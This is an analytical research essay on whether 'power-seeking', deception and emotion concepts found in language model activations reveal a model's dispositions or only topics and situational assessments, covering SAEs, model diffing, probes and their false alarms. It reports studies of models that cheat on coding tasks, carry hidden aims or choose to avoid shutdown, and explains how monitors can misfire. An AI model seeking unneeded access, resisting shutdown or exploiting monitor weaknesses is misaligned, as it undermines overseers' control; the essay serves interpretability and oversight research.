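Here the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty on total strength. The squared error comes from the noise, because large errors are improbable. The other term comes from the prior on total strength, under which probability falls exponentially as the total grows. SAE training uses the same two penalties.

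Girrbach and Akata conclude that an SAE's features are thematic components rather than directions suited to steering. If they are right, the "power-seeking" value on one of the server agent's tokens estimates how much of that theme, combined with file administration and other themes, is needed to account for the activation. That value could easily be slightly above zero for a directory listing full of owners, groups and permissions.

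I think the derivation supports less than the paper's title suggests, for a simple reason.

The same objective fits any activation that is a sum of a few directions, regardless of how later layers use them. If later layers used one of these directions to determine whether the model takes a permission, an SAE could still find it with this formula. Girrbach and Akata also work with embeddings of whole documents and images, whereas the server agent's activations belong to single tokens in the middle of a task. The derivation does show that SAE training doesn't favour features that drive behaviour over features that track themes.

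### Cake on random web pages

Training data can also leave a concept active on unrelated text. The best evidence for this is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). Neel Nanda, who doubted that results from model organisms carry over to real models, advised the project.

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, is a form of model diffing, which means comparing a model's activations before and after further training. They run both versions on the same text and subtract:

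$$\delta_{j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{j} - h^{\text{base}}_{j}$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_{j}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation at token $j$ in the middle layer, and $h^{\text{base}}_{j}$ is the original model's. They average this difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on text about the fine-tuning subject, the average should contain little readable information.

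To read the difference, they insert it into a prompt of repeated words, which leads the model to output words for whatever the vector represents. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answers unrelated requests.

One of their models had trained on invented documents containing false facts about baking cakes, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. On random web text, the difference read as "Culinary" with a probability of 52%, followed by the Korean word for "you" and, much further down, "masterful". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing instructions for baking cakes.

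The team tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. At the most revealing token position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

Since people are good at seeing patterns in lists of words, Minder and colleagues gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. It also received samples of steered text, but no hints about the subject. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, with 2 for getting the broad objective:

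| Agent | Questions it could put to the models | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readouts | None | 82% | 24% |
| With the readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the false-fact models, the agent only had to identify the topic. For the models trained on harmful advice, it had to identify either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. Without asking any questions, the agent spotted bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six harmful-advice models, even though all six had become broadly misaligned. The model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". These words describe the topic of its training text, and an honest financial adviser might have used them too.

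To find out why the traces exist, the researchers removed them by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\delta$ with the original model's. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two of the models got better and the third got slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced a control direction. The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting. When every training document is about cake, a model can do well by representing cake all the time, without learning when cake is relevant.

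If so, adding other material should weaken the trace, and it did. The team mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 invented documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. In the Llama model the false beliefs also weakened, so some of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. In the Qwen and Gemma models the beliefs weakened considerably less. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned from the documents while losing most of the trace.

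### The same behaviour with different traces

The most useful test of the topic view would hold behaviour fixed and vary only the training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They installed each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often when its subject came up. On other subjects, the quirk appeared in only 0.14% of replies on average.

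They then tried to detect the quirks with several tools, including the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They used the oracle on prompts unrelated to the quirk, and its success varied a great deal between models that behaved alike. Quirks were among the hardest to find when the team had built them into the model's original preference training, or had trained a fresh model to imitate one that already had the quirk. How easily a disposition can be detected on unrelated prompts therefore depends heavily on how the model acquired it.

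Readable traces may not simply be damage from crude training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If the traces were damage, we would expect the opposite. They did find that training on invented documents left traces in the cake models, which scored 75% to 78% on a scale where 100% means no more trace than in the original model.

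One of Minder and colleagues' own models, which loves cats, is also hard to explain on the topic view. It was trained only on number sequences produced by another model with the same preference, yet its activations on random web text decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". No training document was about cats, so the trace must come from the preference the model picked up, although training without other text mixed in may still explain why the trace was active everywhere. This is only one model, but it shows that an activation can be an artefact of narrow training and still correctly indicate a disposition.

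### The deception words again

The reward-hacking model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had also trained on invented documents, and deception words were already common in its readouts before any reinforcement learning. A defender of the topic view would explain this the same way as the cake model, by saying that the documents repeatedly linked coding with cheating, so a coding request now activates "fake" and "trick" whether or not the model is inclined to cheat.

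One objection to this view is that the signal followed the model's behaviour. It rose with reinforcement learning and fell with safety training, and neither stage is described as adding documents about cheating. Defenders of the view can answer that reinforcement learning trained the model on its own attempts, many of which were cheats. Cheating was therefore still the subject of much of its training, and safety training on other subjects might have diluted it. But if a model's own misbehaviour counts as training data about misbehaviour, almost any trained disposition will come with matching data, and the topic view no longer predicts anything different from the disposition view.

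In the cake trace, "culinary" turned up on random web pages, whereas the deception words were absent on prompts that weren't about coding. The deception words therefore can't be a constant offset that the model adds to everything, though they could still be an association with code. The "reward" and "bias" that Gurnee and colleagues found in the model with the hidden aim look more like the cake trace, since they appeared even on a multiplication problem. That model also has no readouts from successive stages of training, so nobody can check whether the words changed along with its behaviour.

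*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) averages the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original on generic text, then passes it through the original model's Jacobian lens. Researchers could apply this method to the model with the hidden aim. If "reward" ranked near the top on random web pages, where no assistant is speaking, its appearance on an arithmetic question would look like a general effect of training. If it ranked there only where the assistant begins its reply, the model would at least associate reward with the assistant.

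The objection from narrow training is much weaker for models that companies sell. Minder and colleagues found that the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, and that training on a moderately narrow field left a fainter trace than very narrow training did. An unexpected "power" activation in a production model is therefore unlikely to be a trace of narrow training, unless the company trained the model heavily on one subject late in the process. Proponents of the topic view would otherwise have to attribute the activation to associations from pretraining, which are harder to isolate because every model has them.

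### A control that would decide it

Suppose researchers trained a model on many documents about AI systems that quietly extend their own permissions, diluted with ordinary text, and then checked that it was no more likely than before to take unneeded access during a server task. They would then look for power concepts on recipes, sums and requests to clear a disk. If the concepts were about as active as in a model that does take the extra access, activation could not be used to tell the two models apart, and the topic view would be right on the point that matters most for monitoring. If the concepts stayed inactive, training on such documents would not be enough to explain these activations in other models.

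Researchers could also run the reverse experiment: reward a model for taking access it doesn't need, in an environment whose text never discusses power, and check whether power-seeking concepts then activate on unrelated requests. This would also test the worry that a well-practised habit might leave no detectable sign in the model's activations.

Some existing studies use parts of this design. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses one model trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations, and adds a fourth trained on benign medical advice. Comparing the two medical models separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of the medical topic. But ordinary medical advice doesn't discuss harm at length, whereas a control for power would need text that discusses power at length without making the model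 seek it.

The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then had to choose between two actions in the role of an AI assistant. The bad option usually offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown, so these questions are closer to power-seeking than most of the evidence on either side.

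| What the model read | Bad choices, on situations the documents covered | Bad choices, on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results suggest that an activation is not necessarily harmless just because it comes from training data. Training on text about AI changed the models' choices, in some cases by a lot, so a document can affect a model's behavior as well as its activations. An engineer who learned that "power" was active because of stories in a model's training data would still need to find out whether those stories had affected its behavior.

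But one pair of models comes close to the control. One model was trained on millions of extra stories about misbehaving AI, and the other wasn't. In situations the stories didn't cover, the first model chose the bad option no more often than the second. After both were trained as assistants in the same way, the first chose it less often than the second, even in situations the stories did cover. Other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm, so the result depends on how they are added. The models also only picked between two described actions, which is very different from running commands on a server.

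Tice and colleagues tested their models' choices but did not compare how active the concepts of power and deception were inside them on ordinary requests. They have released the models, so others could make that comparison. If activation reflects only topic or training data, these concepts should be more active in the assistant trained on the extra stories, even though it behaves slightly better. If activation reflects disposition, they should be no more active in that assistant, and perhaps less.

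## The view that the model is assessing a situation or a character

On the situational reading, an active "power" concept in a language model often reflects an assessment that power is at stake in the scene, or that a user or a character is seeking it. A fraud investigator at a bank, for example, thinks about fraud all day. An observer who could see which subjects she was thinking about, but not what she thought about them, might suspect her of planning a theft.

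On this view, as on the topic view, activation does not reveal an aim, but it should depend on the facts of the situation and not on the words used. The concept's activation should change when a single digit changes what a request means, and it should stay weak when a harmless request contains alarming words. Since a model may need to recognise a grab for control in order to decline it, a careful model could set off a monitor for "power" more often than a careless one.

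### Concepts and attitudes

The philosophical case for this reading rests on a distinction that Chalmers (2025) draws in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* between finding the concepts a system is using and finding its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is closed. An attitude is the system's relation to a proposition, such as believing, wanting, fearing or merely supposing it. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal.

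Take the sentence "The company will shut down the assistant tonight". The concept "shutdown" could be active in a model under any of these attitudes:

| Attitude to the sentence | What the model might be doing |
|---|---|
| Believing it | Telling a customer to save his work before the service closes |
| Wanting it | Helping an engineer through the shutdown checklist and pointing out a step that would delay it |
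| Fearing it | Looking for a way to put the shutdown off |
| Intending it | Running the shutdown script itself |
| Supposing it | Working out, at a manager's request, which reports would stop arriving |
| Attributing a fear of it to someone else | Summarising a novel in which a robot dreads the switch |

A safety team would worry about the model that fears the shutdown, and perhaps about the one that intends it, if nobody had asked for the script. But a probe for "shutdown" might fire in all six cases.

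None of this requires a model to have a mind. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. For example, a thermostat might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. Both states concern temperature, so someone who found only the concept "temperature" inside the thermostat wouldn't know which state they had found.

Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to explain what makes an internal state represent something. Information principles appeal to what the state correlates with, and use principles appeal to what it makes the system do. Desire depends heavily on use, because a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Probes depend mainly on information. A belief about power and a desire for power can both correlate with text about power, so the correlation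 doesn't separate them. Chalmers therefore thinks that probing works for belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals. He is a little more open about SAEs and thinks it possible that some of their features encode attitudes, though the published work he reviews doesn't make this clear.

He also notices an ambiguity in SAE labels. The "sycophancy" feature fires when the model is being sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without thinking of it as flattery, or even without having the concept. Sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept. A feature labelled "power-seeking" could likewise represent either the thought that someone is seeking power or the model's own power-seeking.

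### A change of dose

The cleanest evidence that the model is assessing a situation comes from two prompts in which a cheerful user reports having taken Tylenol and being free of pain. The dose is 1,000 mg in one prompt, which is standard, and 8,000 mg in the other, which is a dangerous overdose. The user doesn't mention danger in either.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. In a production model, the top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" when the prompt described an ordinary dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it described an overdose. For the same prompts, the readout from the base model, the version from before post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, contained "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

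The two prompts are nearly identical, so the difference is hard to attribute to topic. It also doesn't suggest that the model is disposed to be dangerous, because "dangerous" is the model's assessment of the dose. A monitor that searched readouts for alarming words would have flagged the model for detecting an overdose.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, got a similar result with a different tool, probes they built for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "terrified" probe was more active at the higher dose. Early layers showed no clear difference. It appeared in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. Since the user felt great, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation during the user's message as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation rather than the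 speaker's expressed emotion.

Some people doubt that these probes detect anything so sophisticated. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests a much cruder tool, static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context, and averages them over a passage. The original probes came from stories written under a rule against naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors could identify the emotion in stories written under the same rule, including stories on new topics. This works because such stories still contain words related to the emotion. In one of the original examples, a story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that tend to occur near it.

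Vectors for the emotion words alone recovered most of what probes built from stories did, though the probes scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the topic view, although the original stories are not public, so the comparison tests the method and not Claude itself. Decoding an emotion from a story is therefore poor evidence that the model has assessed anything. The Tylenol prompts are better evidence, because changing one number barely changes an average of word vectors, and a lexicon has no later layers in which the meaning of the dose could emerge.

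### Emotions that can belong to anyone

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked whose emotion a probe picks up. To build the probes, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

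To separate the speakers, they generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and set the two speakers' emotions independently, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. This gave them four probes for each emotion:

- the assistant's emotion, read during the assistant's turns
- the assistant's emotion, read during the human's turns
- the human's emotion, read during the human's turns
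- the human's emotion, read during the assistant's turns

The probes grouped by who was talking. They should have grouped by person if the model kept one kind of fear for the assistant and another for humans. The assistant's fear while the assistant spoke had almost the same direction as the human's fear while the human spoke. The listener's fear had a different direction, also common to the assistant and the human, and nearly at right angles to the speaker's. The probes hardly changed when the researchers renamed the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2".

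*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls these representations "relationally indexed" and argues that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. "Afraid" works a bit like the word "here", which refers to a different place depending on who says it.

The model represents which person has which emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people had different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. At a word such as "her", activation for the emotion of the woman it referred to rose in the later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. In a separate test with eight prompts, emotion activations at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated (0.11) with those at the colon after "Assistant", where the reply begins. Activation for "loving" rose at the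 colon whatever the user's mood. Activations at the colon also predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

The researchers could not find a representation of an emotion that stayed active for as long as a character had that emotion. They trained a linear probe on dialogues in which a speaker's emotion was described beforehand and then expressed, hidden or left aside. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the speaker was hiding it and in 39% where the conversation was about something neutral, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it responded very weakly to ordinary documents, and even the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form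 that a linear probe can't read, or in the stored values that attention uses to look back at earlier text, where the model could retrieve it when needed.

This weakens the disposition view's prediction that a lasting state must show up everywhere. If emotions are a guide, a model can retrieve a character's state, such as fear, when it matters, without representing it at every token. But emotions may not be a good guide, since they come and go in a way that aims usually don't.

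Sofroniew and colleagues also looked at where their emotion probes were most active in transcripts of the model's reinforcement learning tasks. This was mostly where the task called for emotional text, such as playing an emotional character, or where the model was reading emotional material. In other cases, the emotion seemed to be the Assistant's reaction. For example, the "angry" probe was active while the model refused to help design features that exploit children. A "power" concept could similarly be active during a refusal.

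Researchers who studied emotion concepts in language models expect many of their findings to apply to other concepts. If power is one of them, the same direction in the model's activations would be active for a dictator in a history essay, a user scheming against a colleague, and an agent acquiring permissions. Its activation would show that power was relevant at that point in the text, but not whose power it was.

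The view that the model is assessing a character should not reassure anyone when that character is the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the Assistant as a character that the model writes, and they found that adding the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often on coding tasks. Unlike a character in a novel, the Assistant can have direct effects on the world, because a real server executes the commands that the model writes for its server agent. If the model assesses the Assistant as a character who grabs control and writes its actions to match, the result is a power-seeking agent, even if the underlying representation is only of a character.

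### Recognising a dangerous request

Another way to test for assessment is to see whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, taking its 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. A model that reacted only to vocabulary should have trouble telling the two sets apart.

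They read the Jacobian lens at the last token before the reply, take the top 100 words at every layer, and count how many belong to a fixed list of terms about risk, illegality and refusal. Adding up the layers gives each prompt $p$ a total $T(p)$. The score for a model is

$$\text{SafetyAUC} = P\big[\,T(p_D) > T(p_N)\,\big]$$

where $p_D$ is a dangerous prompt and $p_N$ a harmless one, both picked at random. It is the chance that the dangerous prompt has the higher total. Suppose that two dangerous prompts have totals of 9 and 4, and two harmless ones have 5 and 1. Of the four possible pairs, the dangerous prompt wins three, and the score is 0.75. A model whose readouts contained as many of these words on harmless prompts as on dangerous ones would score about 0.5.

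Prosvirnin and colleagues applied this to six open-weight models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including one with extra safety training and one "uncensored" version. They report that the score distinguishes models with strong internal safety mechanisms from models with weak ones, and conclude that the signal follows the meaning of a request rather than its wording.

The comparison prompts make this much more convincing than prompts about, say, recipes would. But the dangerous and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks, so they may also differ in length or style. The word list is a more serious problem for this question because it combines words about risk with words about refusing. A high total could mean that the model has detected a danger or that it is about to refuse, and the two can occur separately. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found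 separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In that work, some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

A model can therefore recognise a danger and refuse, recognise it and help anyway, or fail to recognise it. Prosvirnin and colleagues stress that a model with a high score can still give a harmful answer. So even if the server agent's "power-seeking" feature reflected an accurate judgment, it would not show what the agent was about to do.

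### The Assistant's own viewpoint

Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that the Assistant is one character among many, but results from the Jacobian lens suggest that post-training changes whose perspective a model's activations reflect. On the Tylenol prompts, the base model's readout described what the user was feeling, while the post-trained model's readout reflected the Assistant's opinion of the dose, even though the user was still talking.

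Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The base and post-trained models both expressed sympathy in their replies, and words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top of both readouts at that point. Those words also ranked at or near the top while the model was still reading the message, more so in the post-trained model than in the base model. Nine prompts are not many, but the researchers saw similar differences in other kinds of prompt. They suggest that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will say next and can use the tokens in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's response.

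Roleplay tests more directly whether the Assistant is just another character. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 roles, among them a demon, a cynic, a parent and a poet. They also gave it 12 long conversations, written by another model, in which the Assistant gradually drifts away from its usual personality. In both settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens output at the word "Assistant" that opens each reply. They did not when the instructions simply identified the assistant as Claude, and in the base model they never did, even on the same transcripts. The lens wasn't copying "disclaimer" from the text, because the word didn't appear there.

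We would not expect a model that treated all characters alike to mark the demon as fictional and not Claude. The researchers interpret the two words as a sign that the model distinguishes the role from what it would say by default. This could help in interpreting power concepts. If "power" appeared while a model played a usurper, "fictional" beside it would suggest that the ambition was the character's. That inference would be unreliable, though, because a model may also represent a scene as fictional when it treats the scene as a possible test, and then the word would describe the scenario and not the speaker.

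There are also signs that the model monitors itself. When Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about something while copying out a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. The researchers consider this their most speculative case of self-monitoring, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

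One result from the emotion study doesn't fit the situational reading well. Post-training changed the emotions active just before the Assistant's reply in nearly the same way on neutral questions as on emotionally charged ones (a correlation of 0.90). It raised gloomy and reflective emotions and lowered playful and enthusiastic ones. Because the shift is much the same whatever the user asks, it can't be an assessment of the question. It looks more like a lasting trait of the Assistant, but it may only be a tone of voice, since the change was largest in the late layers that prepare the reply.

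The two studies are compatible because a model can use the same direction to represent anyone's fear, while post-training makes the Assistant's reactions the ones that appear most often in its activations. A power concept active in a post-trained model is therefore more likely to be the Assistant's own thought than it would be in a base model. But the Assistant's own thought can still be about someone else's situation, as "WARNING" was about another person's overdose.

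### Whose aim is it?

When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results that an auditor had planted, its readout included "fake" and "fraud". Both words also filled the readouts of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although the deceiver was the auditor in the first case and presumably the model in the second. The lens lists words without showing how they relate to each other, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "power", "assistant" and "administrator" in one readout could mean that the assistant wants the administrator's power, or that the administrator fears the assistant's power.

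The missing information is which concept goes with which person or thing, which researchers call binding. Chalmers describes a method from Feng and colleagues (2024) that recovers it in simple cases, such as texts about where people live. One probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third checks which name and which country share the same values in a small part of the activation reserved for such links. Together, the probes can identify that Greg lives in Italy. Adapted to the server case, the method might distinguish "the assistant controls the backups" from "the other team controls the backups". Chalmers considers it promising but still highly regimented. It recovers facts and doesn't address attitudes, such as whether the assistant wants to control the backups.

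A simpler test would compare pronouns. If the power concept is part of the model's picture of itself, it should be active when the Assistant says "I" and not when the text says "he" or "the user". The test also has to separate the Assistant's "I" from the user's, because the emotion results show that the directions follow whoever is speaking. A fair test would need the Assistant's "I", the user's "I", the "I" of a villain whom the Assistant is quoting, and "he" in both speakers' turns, all in sentences about the same act. Gurnee and colleagues found deception words at an inserted "I" in the cheating model, which is suggestive, but they took all three of their readings in the Assistant's turn, so they had no other speaker to compare with.

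Such a test could also miss a concept that is present. Gurnee and colleagues cite research by Bogdan and Lindsey in which a model stored the same trait in one format for the person currently under discussion and in another for someone mentioned earlier. The model could use only the first format to answer direct questions. The speaker's and the listener's emotions also lay along different directions. A researcher who learned a "power" direction at "I" and then looked for it at "he" might find nothing because the format had changed, and wrongly conclude that the model applied the concept only to itself. Avoiding this error requires a separate probe for each position.

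Even if we knew whom the model had bound a concept to, we would not know whether the concept was part of a belief or a desire. The model with the hidden aim is the hardest case for the situational reading, because "reward" and "bias" were active on a multiplication problem, which has no scene to assess and no character to describe. The best answer is that the model was assessing its own situation, as an assistant whose replies a biased reward model would score. The concepts would then be about the model itself, but they could still be part of a belief rather than a desire.

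Chalmers's account of desire suggests that we can test whether a model wants control or only recognises it by changing what the model believes about how to get control and seeing whether its actions change accordingly. An experimenter could tell the server agent in one version of the task that joining the backup group would give it lasting control of the server, and in another that the membership expires in a minute and gives it nothing. Joining would not affect the disk in either version. An agent that only recognises control should represent it more strongly in the first version but not join the group in either, whereas an agent that wants control should join more often in the first.

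## How often these concepts activate on benign prompts, and compared with what

The most direct measurement would be how often features for power-seeking, or for the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts, activate across a broad set of benign prompts in a model not trained to misbehave. Nobody appears to have published this. A search of preprints since mid-2025 found no such study, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

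*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for techniques that uncover hidden behaviours, comes fairly close to measuring how often these concepts activate on benign prompts. It gives an auditing agent the SAE features that fire on 50 held-out prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. But researchers had trained the models to have hidden behaviours, and the tool gives the auditor leads without reporting how often any concept activates. Templeton and colleagues used a single prompt for comparison, excluding features that also fired on a question about the weather.

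Even if someone reported that a "power-seeking" feature activated in 3% of a chatbot's conversations, the number would mean little without a comparison. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from probes for deception.

### What counts as often

Researchers usually measure a feature's frequency by the share of tokens on which it fires. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each using 32 features per token. The median feature fired on 0.24%, 0.43% or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the kind of autoencoder.

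Those rates sound tiny, but a prompt has many tokens. If a feature fires on 0.43% of tokens, and each token is an independent draw, the chance that it fires at least once in a prompt of 500 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0043)^{500} \approx 0.88$$

Real firings cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a feature described as "active on most prompts" may be quite ordinary, because it only has to fire somewhere in each of those prompts.

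How often a feature fires also depends on the size of the SAE. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million features, the average feature fired on less than 0.001% of tokens. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing texts that activate a chosen feature, discards features that rare because they are almost never on. It also discards features that fire on more than 2% of tokens. Between those limits, its definitions of low-density (rare) and high-density (common) features depend on the SAE. A feature that fires on 0.08% of tokens counts as low-density in its SAEs for Gemma, a Google model, but high-density in its SAEs for Llama. A rate for "power" therefore needs to be reported with the rates of other features in the same SAE.

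### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some features fire on far more text than this. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and SAEs typically contain a substantial number of dense features. These reflect something in the model and are not just artifacts of the SAE's training. When the researchers removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, it had hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still had dense features.

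Much of what they reflect is routine processing, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, promoting words that begin with a particular letter, and helping regulate how certain the model is about the next token. None of the six kinds that Sun and colleagues describe concerns power or any other goal.

One kind of feature seems to follow whatever the text is currently about, so it could easily mislead an observer. A pair of these features switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with pairs like this and asked a second model which of the two features' topics the new text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the topics came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from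 other passages. Someone who labelled such a feature from a few passages about a boardroom fight might call it "power", and then find "power" active in much of what the model reads.

This is a particular problem for the disposition view. An aim that a model keeps available in every reply could well produce a dense feature, but so does a paragraph counter, and we can't distinguish the two by frequency alone. Comparing the model with one without the aim can help, because a paragraph counter should be dense in both. This is why the absence of "reward" and "bias" from the model without the hidden aim mattered.

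### Flags that a threshold guarantees

Even when a feature's strength varies continuously, a monitor has to turn it into a yes or no, and one simple method is to pick a percentile. Here is an invented example. A company tracks 1,000 features during a training run and flags a sample whenever a feature exceeds its own 99th percentile for that run. Each feature then flags 1% of the samples, whatever it represents and however the model behaves. The expected number of flags per sample is

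$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

This holds even if the features tend to fire together, because expected values add regardless of correlation. If 20 of the features have power-related labels, a run of 50,000 samples will produce 10,000 power flags on average, whether or not the model is harmless.

The flags can still help an engineer decide which samples to read first, but they don't measure how often the power concept is active, because the company fixed the share of samples flagged when it picked the percentile.

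A percentile threshold is more informative when the engineer calculates it on one set of prompts and applies it to another. Suppose the feature exceeds the threshold on 1% of general chat but 4% of server tasks. Then something about server tasks, or about what the model does in them, raises the feature, though this comparison can't show which.

### False alarms from deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe with a threshold of this second kind. They told Llama 3.3 70B to be honest or dishonest, followed the instruction with the same factual statements in both cases, and trained a linear classifier to tell the activations apart. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public dataset. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

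Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores on ordinary replies. When they based the threshold on whole-reply scores instead, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop implies that the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

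A false alarm rate on everyday requests also doesn't carry over to stranger ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of the original probes on honest tasks that look like deception on the surface:

| Honest task | Share of replies that the probes flagged |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", answering a counterfactual, or reciting a line as an actor | 87% to 100% |
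| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a liar's words | Below 36% |

In one recital task, an actor playing a student rehearses an excuse about his grandmother's surgery. The actor has told everyone it's a rehearsal, so nobody in the scene is being deceived. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes react to role-play, to false statements, or to text related to deception, and can't distinguish lying from acting. They also note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the probes can detect deception as a topic. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because the translation prompts describe a lie at length and the probes flagged far fewer of the replies to them.

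Max von Klinski, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes detect other than lies. In one test, a model is asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", ignores the bracket instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one, and the exception did badly on other tests. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to detect disobedience, since a model trained to be honest is usually breaking a rule when it lies. They trained a new probe on data that included obedient false answers, and it separated correct answers from wrong ones perfectly on this test.

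A probe for power could have a similar problem, because texts in which someone seizes control usually also mention control. Unless the training data includes texts in which someone seizes control without any mention of it, as well as harmless discussions of power, the probe is unlikely to learn to distinguish seizing control from discussing it.

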